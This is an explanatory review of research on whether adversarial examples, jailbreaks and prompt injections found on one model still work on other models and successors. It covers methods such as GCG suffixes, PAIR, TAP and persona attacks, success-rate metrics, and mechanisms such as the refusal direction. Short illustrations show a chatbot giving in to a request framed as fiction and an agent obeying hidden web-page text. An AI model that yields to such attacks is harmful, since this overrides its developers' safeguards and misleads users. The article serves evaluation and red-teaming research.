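# Do adversarial attack findings transfer across model generations and paradigm shifts?

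## What it means for an attack finding to transfer

An adversarial attack on an AI model is an input built to make the model fail, for example by misreading a picture or giving help that it should refuse. An attack transfers when researchers find it on one model, the source model, and it also works on another, the target model. The target may be a rival company's product or the source's own successor, which testers must judge partly on what they learned from the source. Attacking a model thoroughly takes time and developers replace models quickly, so testers need to know how much of the old evidence still applies. The answer depends on whether they expect the exact attack or the flaw behind it to carry over, because an attack's wording can stop working while the flaw remains.

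### Three kinds of attack

The oldest kind is the adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person. The researchers added a small, precisely computed pattern to one of them, and a neural network classified that one as a yield sign.

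Jailbreaks are attacks on models that write text. *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a jailbreak roughly as an attack that transforms a request the model would normally refuse, and that succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original request. For example, suppose a bookshop's chatbot has instructions never to give away the ending of a novel. It refuses when a customer asks directly, but when the customer asks for a speech in a school play in which a librarian recounts the last chapter, the chatbot writes it. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable transformation that works across many requests, though studies differ on how many requests it must work for.

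In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that can browse and act on the user's behalf, to compare three pancake recipes. One of the web pages contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to rank its recipe first. If the agent does so, the injection has worked, and the user may never find out.

Researchers first found transfer in the first of these settings. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's guide to the field, recounts that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples from a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input move the output. One group, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into halves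 and trained networks on each. Images altered to fool a network from the first half caused a 5.9% error rate in one from the second, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the group enlarged the alterations, the error rate rose to 43%, while larger noise still caused under 3%. The other group, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), whose work also dates from 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They trained a stand-in detector on only 100 files, and attacks computed on it evaded the real detector almost as often as attacks computed with full knowledge of the real one. Papernot and colleagues then attacked commercial services whose models they could not inspect. They sent images to a remote model, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. A network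 hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples, and the same strategy achieved rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the Amazon and Google attacks took 800 queries, and that adversarial examples also transfer between different learning techniques, such as neural networks and decision trees.

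### What an attack on a language model runs into

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It picks up most of its knowledge at this stage, including some that its developer would prefer it not to output. Next, in safety training, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, typically by giving it example answers to imitate and rewarding preferred responses. The developer then deploys the model, usually behind system-level safeguards, which are defences outside the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

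Safety measures vary a lot between models. Xu and colleagues tested ten models, and the only alignment method they list for Mistral-7B is a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precede every conversation. For Llama 3 8B they list cleaned pretraining data, two forms of further training and external guardrails, and for OpenAI's o1-mini a training method in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Other defences screen the user's prompt before it reaches the model, intervene while the model is generating, or check the finished answer. An old attack can therefore fail on a new product for reasons that have little to do with the model. If the bookshop installs a filter that blocks any message containing the words "last chapter", the school-play request stops working, even though the chatbot would still comply if the message reached it.

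The attacks themselves come from a handful of methods that recur throughout the research:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses a model's gradients to build a suffix, a string of tokens that often looks like gibberish, which it attaches to the request.
- PAIR has a second language model, the attacker, write a prompt, observe the target's reply and refine the prompt accordingly.
- TAP also relies on an attacker model, but searches over a branching set of candidate prompts and drops the weak ones.
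- PAP rewrites the request as persuasion, with the sort of appeals that people use on one another.
- Fixed templates wrap any request in the same ready-made text, and some tools, such as GPTFuzzer, start from templates and mutate them.

GCG needs access to a model's internals, so it can attack a closed commercial model only with suffixes found on another model. This is one reason it appears so often in this literature. The other methods need only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

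### Four things that can carry over

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish attack instances from attack methods. An attack instance turns one particular prompt into another. An attack method takes a model, a set of prompts and a judge (the person or model that decides what counts as success) and produces instances. They call the attack direct when the method uses the model under test, and a transfer attack when it uses a different one. Both instances and methods rely on a weakness, the property of the model or system that a whole family of attacks exploits. A test produces measurements: success rates, rankings of models by safety, and the cost of a successful attack.

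The bookshop example shows how these can differ. Suppose the testers' method was to have an attacker model propose fictional settings until one worked, and it found the school play after five tries. The shop then updates its chatbot.

The testers begin with replay, sending the old request unchanged. The new chatbot declines because the developer trained it on that request, so the exact input has not transferred. They then run the method again against the new chatbot. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one revised in response to the model it targets. After forty tries, it finds a radio drama that works. The method has transferred, but it needed eight times as many tries. The weakness has transferred as well, since both chatbots apply the no-endings rule less firmly inside fiction than outside it, and somebody with a different method could exploit that. The measurements have not transferred,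 so a report that the attack takes five tries is out of date, and its ranking of this chatbot against a competitor's may be too.

The opposite pattern is just as possible. Two chatbots might each fail on 30% of attacks without sharing a single successful prompt, so the success rate would transfer even though the prompts did not. Or the school-play request might work on a third chatbot that has no rule about endings. The prompt would transfer, but its success would not be evidence that the chatbot is vulnerable to requests framed as fiction.

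Measurements by Xu and colleagues show that an attack method can work across many models even when the prompts it produces for one model mostly fail on others. Run directly against ten models, GPTFuzzer and PAP had similar average success rates of 52% and 49%. Xu and colleagues also took prompts that each method had built on one of four source models and tried them on three other models. PAP's prompts succeeded 36% of the time and GPTFuzzer's 8%. The three targets were not among the original ten, so the fall from 52% to 8% is not a clean comparison, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods on the same targets. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the direct success rates alone.

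*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a review of attacks on deep learning, uses an older scheme that sorts transfer by how different the two models are. Its three levels, from easy to hard, are transfer between networks of the same architecture trained on different data, between different architectures trained for the same task, and between networks for different tasks. These levels don't specify what has carried over, so a full description of a transfer result needs to include both that and how different the models are.

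### Success rates, transfer rates and baselines

The usual measurement is the attack success rate, or ASR. Over N attempts, with S counted as 1 for each attempt that the judge marks as a success and 0 otherwise:

ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Judges make mistakes, and they make more on some models than on others. Even with a perfect judge, an attack's success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many studies report the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several tries succeeded. If a single try works with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that gets through only 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries. They chose 392 because a published comparison had allowed one method that many responses per request while allowing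 GCG one. The published success rates, 89% and 31% respectively, therefore measure different things. The same problem arises when a tester compares last year's one-try rate for an old model with this year's best-of-many rate for its successor.

For transfer, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard definition, under the name "fooling rate". Let P be the number of attacks that succeed on the source model, and Q the number of those that also succeed on the target:

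transfer rate = Q / P

Xu and colleagues instead calculate a "transfer ratio": the share of all source-built prompts that succeed on the target, including those that failed on the source, divided by the source ASR. Unlike Q / P, this ratio can exceed 1. It averaged 1.34 for PAIR, probably, in their view, because prompts written against a well-defended source can fail there and still succeed on a weaker target. Two papers may therefore correctly report different "transfer" figures for the same experiment.

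An invented example shows how the figures relate. Testers write 400 attack prompts and try every one on both models.

| | Succeed on target | Fail on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on source | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Failed on source | 8 | 312 | 320 |
| All prompts | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The ASR is 20% on the source (80 of 400) and 5% on the target (20 of 400). The transfer rate is 12 of 80, or 15%. Xu and colleagues' ratio would be 5% divided by 20%, or 0.25.

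The 15% transfer rate has to be judged against other success rates on the target. It is three times the 5% rate for all 400 prompts and six times the 2.5% rate (8 of 320) for prompts that had failed on the source. Success on the source therefore helped predict which prompts would work on the target, even though most of the successful ones stopped working. If 48 of the 320 had succeeded on the target instead of 8, the transfer rate would still be 15%, but the failed prompts would do equally well, and the source results would not help identify dangerous prompts. Even with the actual results, testers who replayed only past successes would miss 8 of the 20 prompts that work on the target.

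A second baseline is how the target behaves without an attack, which Szegedy and colleagues reported. A simple linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of images altered to fool a small neural network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so the attack did not raise its error rate. Transfer was clear in the other direction. The network misclassified 48.1% of images altered for the linear classifier, compared with none of the originals and only 5% of images with random noise about twice as strong.

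Attacks on language models need the same check, with the plain request in place of the unaltered image. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the study they re-examined had scored 88% on that model with about as many tries, under a slightly different judge. Most of the jailbreak's apparent success could therefore have come from asking repeatedly.

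Transfer rates between two models can also differ by direction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a standard digit classifier, then a larger one of the same type with adversarial examples included in its training. Attacks built on the first fooled the second 19.6% of the time, while attacks built on the second fooled the first 40.9% of the time. A tester who replays old attacks on a newer model measures only transfer from the older model to the newer one. In this case, replaying old attacks would have been adequate, because new attacks built on the second classifier with the same quick method fooled it at a similar rate, 17.9%. But this result covers only one simple method on handwritten digits, and it doesn't show how well the second classifier would have resisted stronger attacks.

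## Why one input can fool different models

An attacker computes an adversarial example from the weights of one network. The same example often fools networks whose weights the attacker never used, including those with a different architecture or those trained from a different random starting point. If researchers knew which shared property of two models causes this and could measure it easily, testers could estimate which old findings apply to a new model before attacking it.

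### Fragile features in the training data

One explanation, from work on image classifiers, is that different networks learn the same unreliable clues from their data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training rewards a classifier only for correct answers. Photographs of cats show ears and tails, but they might also contain a faint texture that people can't see and that is rarer in photographs of dogs. A classifier will use the texture as readily as the ears. An attacker can replace the texture, unlike the ears, without visibly changing the picture.

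Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

useful: average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

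A non-robust feature helps a model make correct predictions, but an attacker can reverse it by altering the input slightly. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so an alteration that reverses those features will mislead both.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. For example, they would take a picture of a dog, add a small adversarial alteration that made a standard classifier label it "cat", then file it under "cat". After doing this to every picture, they trained a new network on the set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly when the researchers had picked the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed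 rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

The fixed-rule result is lower but more convincing. With random labels, a little information from visible features can leak into the training set. Under the fixed rule, the visible features all point to the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing. The trained network must instead have learned from the alterations, so they contained information about cats and dogs.

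Ilyas and colleagues used the same training set to test the explanation for transfer. They computed the alterations on a network called ResNet-50, then trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set. They also measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The transferred attacks most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the mislabelled pictures. The result fits the explanation, though five data points can't establish much.

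Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who designed adversarial examples not to transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. Some attacks therefore exploit patterns in the data, while others exploit the peculiarities of a single network. There is good reason to expect only the first kind to keep working after the original network is replaced.

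### Attacks on the input and attacks inside the model

This explanation does not easily account for a later result. Adversarial images transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but two research groups found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that the difference comes from where the attack is applied. Each layer of a network turns the input into a new list of numbers, called a representation. An attacker can alter the input itself or, with access to the model's internals, a representation directly.

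Suppose two hikers have maps of the same island, one with north at the top and the other rotated by an unknown angle. The instruction "Walk to the lighthouse" sends both to the same place, but "Move your finger three centimetres towards the top of the page" doesn't, because it refers to the page instead of the island.

The mathematical version uses two networks that give identical outputs. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and combines them using weights w, so that its output is f(x) = w · φ(x). The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the weights to compensate:

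φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel:

f′(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

The networks f and f′ give the same output for every input, including one that an attacker has altered. If the attacker changes x to x + δ, then f′(x + δ) = f(x + δ), so the attack works equally well on both.

Now suppose that the attacker adds a vector d to the representation. The output of the first network changes by w · d. The output of the second changes by:

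w′ · d = (Qᵀw) · d = w · (Qd)

The attacker added d after the network had applied Q⁻¹, so nothing cancels Q this time. The attack does the same harm only if w · (Qd) happens to equal w · d.

To see how much harm usually carries over, let Q be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. If the attacker can add a vector of length at most ε, the best choice against the first network points along its weights: d = εw/‖w‖. Dividing the harm to the second network by the harm to the first gives what Gupta and colleagues call the transfer ratio:

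R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. The ratio R compares the size of the harm, whereas the transfer rate counts successful attacks. At R = 1 the attack does its full harm to the second network, at R = 0 it does none, and when R is negative it pushes that network's output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wanted.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. R therefore averages zero, and its expected size is approximately:

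average of |R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

For a representation of 4,096 numbers, this is √(2 / (3.1416 × 4,096)), or about 0.012. The effect on the second network is typically about 1.2% of the effect on the first, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. Another bound in the paper puts the chance of it reaching even a tenth of the effect on the first, in either direction, below three in a billion.

The half of the proof about inputs is true by construction, since two networks that compute the same function must have the same weaknesses. Real models compute only roughly the same function, so they could agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still disagree on altered ones, though the fragile-feature account gives a reason to expect agreement on those too. The half about representations assumes a random rotation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ in other ways, so they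 tested the idea on three kinds of model.

Researchers trained ten copies of the same image classifier with different random seeds and computed patterns that would make a network assign any of 20 pictures to a chosen class. Patterns added to the pixels worked on unseen copies about as well as on the networks used to compute them. Patterns added to internal layers worked on the networks used to compute them but rarely on others, with occasional exceptions at the layer nearest the input. Computing these internal patterns against up to seven networks at once didn't help them transfer, and neither did making them larger.

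The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that an attacker feeds into the model in place of the ones it would compute from words. Soft prompts optimised on eight models mostly failed to increase harmful output from other models with representations of the same length. The optimisation was unstable even on the original eight, so this result is weaker than the one for classifiers.

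The third test used text suffixes, without images, on 16 vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to optimise each suffix on two models, then tried it on the other 14. A single suffix could succeed 100% of the time on one target and never on another. Targets built on the same language model as the source tended to be more vulnerable, while sharing a vision component made little or no difference. So text attacks can transfer, but entering through the input doesn't guarantee that they will.

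Representation attacks can transfer between closely related models, an exception that matters for successors. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model (trained it further) on three datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts regularly transferred among these, often with no loss of success. Given the same text, any two of the 13 produced representations that pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. For independently developed models, the average was below 0.05. A second measure, which ignores rotation, separated the groups less well, because some independent pairs also scored as high as 0.99. The two models in such a pair may arrange their representations in the same pattern but orient them differently, and the proof shows why a shared pattern is not enough for a representation attack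 to transfer.

A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, treats this alignment as the deciding factor in whether an attack transfers. Text reaches a model as discrete tokens, but a vision-language model uses its own component to convert images into internal vectors, so an altered image acts like an attack on the model's internal representation.

### Similar models and strong jailbreaks

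Results for text suffixes vary widely, which leaves open which targets a jailbreak will work on. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this question in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models were from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten replies to each input from every model. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

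For ten replies with scores s₁ to s₁₀, they defined two quantities:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the highest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Strength measures how reliably a jailbreak works, and success measures whether it works at all. An input that gets one fully harmful reply and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's representation at the end of every prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers, and listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. If G is the full set of these neighbour links in one model and G′ the set in the other, then:

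similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

The similarity is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. If the two lists for each prompt have 60 neighbours in common, they contain 140 different prompts between them, and the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Values above 0.5 were rare. Rotating all of a model's representations leaves every prompt's neighbours unchanged, so the differences in orientation that defeat representation attacks do not affect this measure. This makes it suitable for studying these jailbreaks, because they are text.

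For each pair of models, the researchers then asked how well strength on the source predicted success on the target. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen input that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but pairs with low similarity varied, and some had high scores. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. In a seminar, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose.

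The AUROC has two drawbacks for testers. First, it measures ranking, so it can be close to 1 even if the target resists nearly every input. If only 20 of the 10,329 inputs worked on a successor, and those 20 had been among the strongest on its predecessor, the score would be almost perfect. Second, Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, but a tester needs only the direction from older to newer.

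Similar models usually come from the same family and may share training data and safety training, any of which could explain the correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity directly through distillation, training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". They used three pairs from different families. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 of the student's own refusals, which they included to preserve its safety training. The training data included none of the teachers' responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

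Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with Gemma-2 27B as teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as student, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the student then worked better on the teacher. Angell called the gains on the fixed set of jailbreaks a little marginal. New GCG suffixes optimised on the students showed larger improvements, with relative gains of around 50% or more for the bigger models.

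This is better evidence of causation than the original correlation, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Distillation makes both a student's answers and its representations more like its teacher's, and either change could be responsible. Distillation also changes which jailbreaks count as strong. One persona jailbreak that Angell described, which gives the model a character to play, scored close to 0.9 against Qwen-2.5 7B but did badly against Llama-3.1 8B. After distillation from Llama, Qwen began to resist it too. When the student loses a weakness that the teacher never had, as here, the input drops out of the set of strong attacks on the student. This raises the average success of the remaining attacks on the teacher, even though the teacher hasn't changed.

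A member of the seminar audience objected that a Llama model would have almost the same representations of harmless prompts before and after refusal training, but would refuse very different things. Angell replied that finding a correlation with harmless prompts was the more demanding test, and agreed that someone could construct counterexamples. But a developer who improves safety training on the same base model produces something close to this counterexample. The similarity score would be high, and many old jailbreaks could still fail. All 20 models in the study already had safety training, so the finding that similar models never showed weak transfer doesn't cover this case.

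Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. In the later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers, which scramble or encode the text of a request. They suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. Ciphers may also transfer less because, as Angell noted, a model sometimes fails to understand the disguised request and gives a useless answer, which the judge doesn't count as a success. Xu and colleagues found a compatible pattern in their own comparison, where the attack with the highest average success on other models, about 43%, exploits language models' tendency to continue an answer once it has begun.

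### What makes a nonsense suffix transfer

It is harder to explain by shared language why GCG's gibberish suffixes transfer, since the method fits them to a single model. Yet in 2023 Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, used suffixes optimised on open models to jailbreak commercial ones. Gupta and colleagues report that suffixes optimised on the open model Vicuna were around 24% effective on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. These are old models, and Angell said in the 2026 seminar that such suffixes don't work very well on most current ones.

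Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what distinguishes the suffixes that transfer. Their analysis relies on the refusal direction, an earlier discovery by Arditi and colleagues. Researchers average a model's internal activations over harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector v to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less. If a is the model's activation vector for a harmful request on its own, and a′ is the vector after an attacker attaches a suffix, then:

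suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

A large push means the suffix has moved the activations far from refusal. Ball and colleagues also measured how far the suffix moved the activations in other directions, how closely the original request aligned with refusal, and how similar the requests were in meaning.

They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four small or medium-sized models, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. When they considered each property separately, push had a strong effect in every model. Increasing push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and about 35 in Llama 2. When they considered the properties together, push mattered most in three models, but in Vicuna the request's own alignment with refusal mattered more. Similarity of meaning explained under 5% of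 the variation in every model. A suffix optimised for one request could fail on it and still work on an unrelated one.

Changing GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push raised the share of suffix and request combinations that succeeded on Llama 3.2 from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best setting. Giving push too much weight lowered the share below its original level. Push therefore seems to contribute to success but not to explain it fully.

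Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues examined transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked reasonably often on Qwen 2.5, and push again helped to explain which ones. So few suffixes from Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2 that the analysis found no significant effects. One pair of small models can't show that this pattern is general, but if it is, suffixes found on a weak model will be little evidence of how vulnerable a better-defended successor is.

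Other types of jailbreak may use a similar mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extracted a vector from a model's activations under one class of jailbreak and used it to make other, very different classes less effective. They also found that effective jailbreaks make a model represent a prompt as less harmful. This suggests that a weakness could survive in a successor even after every known prompt has stopped working. Angell, however, suspected that persona jailbreaks work through a different mechanism from suffixes.

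### Prediction before the test

Each of these accounts can explain a transfer result after the fact, but a tester with a new model needs a prediction. The accounts differ in what they predict and in what they require.

| Account | Successor fine-tuned from the same base | Successor pretrained from scratch | What the forecast requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Attacks carry over unless the new training removes the feature | Attacks carry over if the training data are similar | Knowledge of the training data |
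| Input or representation | Both kinds of attack can carry over | Representation attacks fail; input attacks may work | Knowledge of the successor's origins |
| Similarity and strength | Strong attacks carry over if similarity is high | Same rule, usually with lower similarity | Internal activations on harmless prompts |
| Suffix push | Suffixes carry over if they still push away from refusal | Same rule | Internal activations with the suffix attached |

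The forecast about representation attacks is the clearest, and testers can make it without running the successor. But it covers only attacks that require access to a model's internals. The suffix account is the least useful for prediction because it requires running the successor with a suffix attached, and a tester who has done that could simply read the reply. The fragile-feature account is too coarse to predict which individual prompts will work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even language models with the same training recipe can be vulnerable to different prompts. None of the four accounts allows for a new system-level safeguard.

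Two studies tested their predictions on held-out models. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict, from a base model's internal representations, which jailbreaks would also work on its fine-tuned versions. For models derived from Llama 2 7B Chat, the classifiers were right about 75% of the time or more on a version they hadn't been trained on. The usefulness of that accuracy depends on how many jailbreaks transfer, because if three-quarters do, always predicting success would be right 75% of the time. The result shows that a base model contains some information about its descendants' weaknesses, but it doesn't extend to successors built on a new base.

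In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predicted models' overall attack success rates, rather than whether individual prompts would succeed, without access to the models' internals. They sent the same prompts to 79 models, converted the replies into vectors, and placed models with similar replies close together. They then estimated each held-out model's success rate from those of its neighbours. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, which supports Angell and colleagues' finding that a model's ordinary behaviour helps predict its vulnerability.

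With only five test prompts per new model, Helm and colleagues' best combination of methods missed the true attack success rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points. With 50 of the 2,622 available prompts, they could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. These figures come from a lenient judge that counted nearly any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They also split the models at random, 50 to learn from and 29 to predict, so the method could use newer models to predict older ones, whereas someone testing a successor model has only older models to learn from.

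Their results also show that evidence from other models quickly becomes less useful once testing of the new model begins. One of their methods took a weighted average of two estimates, one from the new model's neighbours and one from its own replies to the test prompts, with weights chosen to give the best predictions. The estimate from the model's own replies received 17% of the weight after one test prompt and 84% after 50.

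## When the architecture changes

The fragile-feature account implies that an attack can survive a change of architecture, because networks of different designs learn from similar data. Researchers could test this from about 2020, when transformers, the design behind most language models, began to rival the convolutional networks that had long dominated image classification. Language models have since started to diversify too. Some no longer generate text one word at a time, and others replace parts of the transformer with components that need less computation.

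### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture. Each filter covers a few pixels at a time and responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or texture. Later layers combine neighbouring responses into larger shapes, so the network needs many layers before it can relate one wheel of a bicycle to the other.

A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 picture becomes a sequence of 196 patches, which the network processes much as a language model processes words. In every layer, self-attention lets each patch draw information from every other patch, so the network can relate the two wheels from the first layer.

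Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured how often attacks transferred between the two designs. They used seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and eight for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures. The attacker could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.062 on ImageNet and 0.031 on the CIFAR sets. For each pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 pictures that both classified correctly, attacked the source model with three standard gradient methods, and recorded the highest error rate any of the three caused on the target.

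Some of their ImageNet results appear below, in percent. The ViT models are vision transformers, and the ResNet and BiT models are convolutional.

| Source model | Error on ViT-B-16 | Error on ViT-L-16 | Error on BiT-50 | Error on ResNet-50 | Error on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | – | 86.7 |

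Adversarial images computed on ResNet-50 fooled a larger ResNet 86.7% of the time but ViT-B-16 only 23.8% of the time. Images computed on ViT-B-16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time. Transformers were still vulnerable to the same attack methods. When Mahmood and colleagues ran their two strongest attacks directly on each model, every classifier's accuracy fell to 0%.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found the same asymmetry and offered an explanation in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They attacked each network directly, then kept either only the fine detail of the alteration, such as pixel-by-pixel speckle, or only the coarse part, such as gradual shading. With a maximum change of 0.01, the fine detail alone cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.6% to 3.3%, but ViT-B/16's only from 75.7% to 33.4%. The coarse part alone left the two networks with similar accuracy, at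 59.0% and 55.8%. A version of ViT-B/16 with convolutional layers at the front fell to 7.3% under the fine-detail attack, so sensitivity to fine detail seems to come with the convolutional layers.

Shao and colleagues suggest that an attack on a convolutional network relies largely on fine detail, to which transformers are less sensitive, while an attack on a transformer has to disturb coarser patterns that both architectures use. If so, architecture affects which fragile features a network learns, and an attack transfers only when it exploits a feature both networks have learned.

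These models also differed in their training, and shared training may affect transfer rates as much as shared architecture does. Most of the highest rates occur within a family, but on CIFAR-10, pictures altered to fool ViT-B-16 also fooled the convolutional BiT-50 43.4% of the time, while pictures altered to fool ResNet-56, another convolutional network, fooled it only 22.5% of the time. Unlike the conventional ResNets, the ViT and BiT models were pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. A tester therefore can't infer from the architecture alone how many old attacks will still work.

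An attacker can also design an attack to work on both architectures. Mahmood and colleagues tested a defence that picks at random between a transformer and a BiT model for each picture. On ImageNet, an attack computed on the transformer alone would succeed about 63% of the time, because it always works when the defence picks the transformer and works 26.3% of the time when it picks the BiT model. The researchers then computed a single alteration from the gradients of both models, giving more weight to the parts of the picture the transformer attended to. This combined attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 74.0% on CIFAR-10.

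That attack required the weights of both models. When an attacker could only send pictures and see the answers, up to 10,000 times per picture, combining the two designs raised accuracy under attack by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Low transfer can thus hinder an outsider while offering little protection against someone with full access. Low transfer can also result from a weak attack. Shao and colleagues cite follow-up work by Naseer and colleagues, who asked whether some researchers had seen poor transfer from transformers because of the models' features or because of how the attacks used them.

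### Image jailbreaks between vision-language models

A typical open vision-language model combines a vision network, a language model and a small connector that turns the vision network's output into input for the language model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Using pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, they adjusted the pixels of one image by gradient descent to make those answers as likely as possible. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the resulting replies were.

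Schaeffer and colleagues' attack worked on every model they applied it to directly, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had undergone safety training. The images were universal jailbreaks, meaning that each worked across many requests. But images optimised on one model had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision network or the same language model. The researchers then optimised images against groups of eight models at once. Each image jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as a single model had required, but still failed on every model outside the group.

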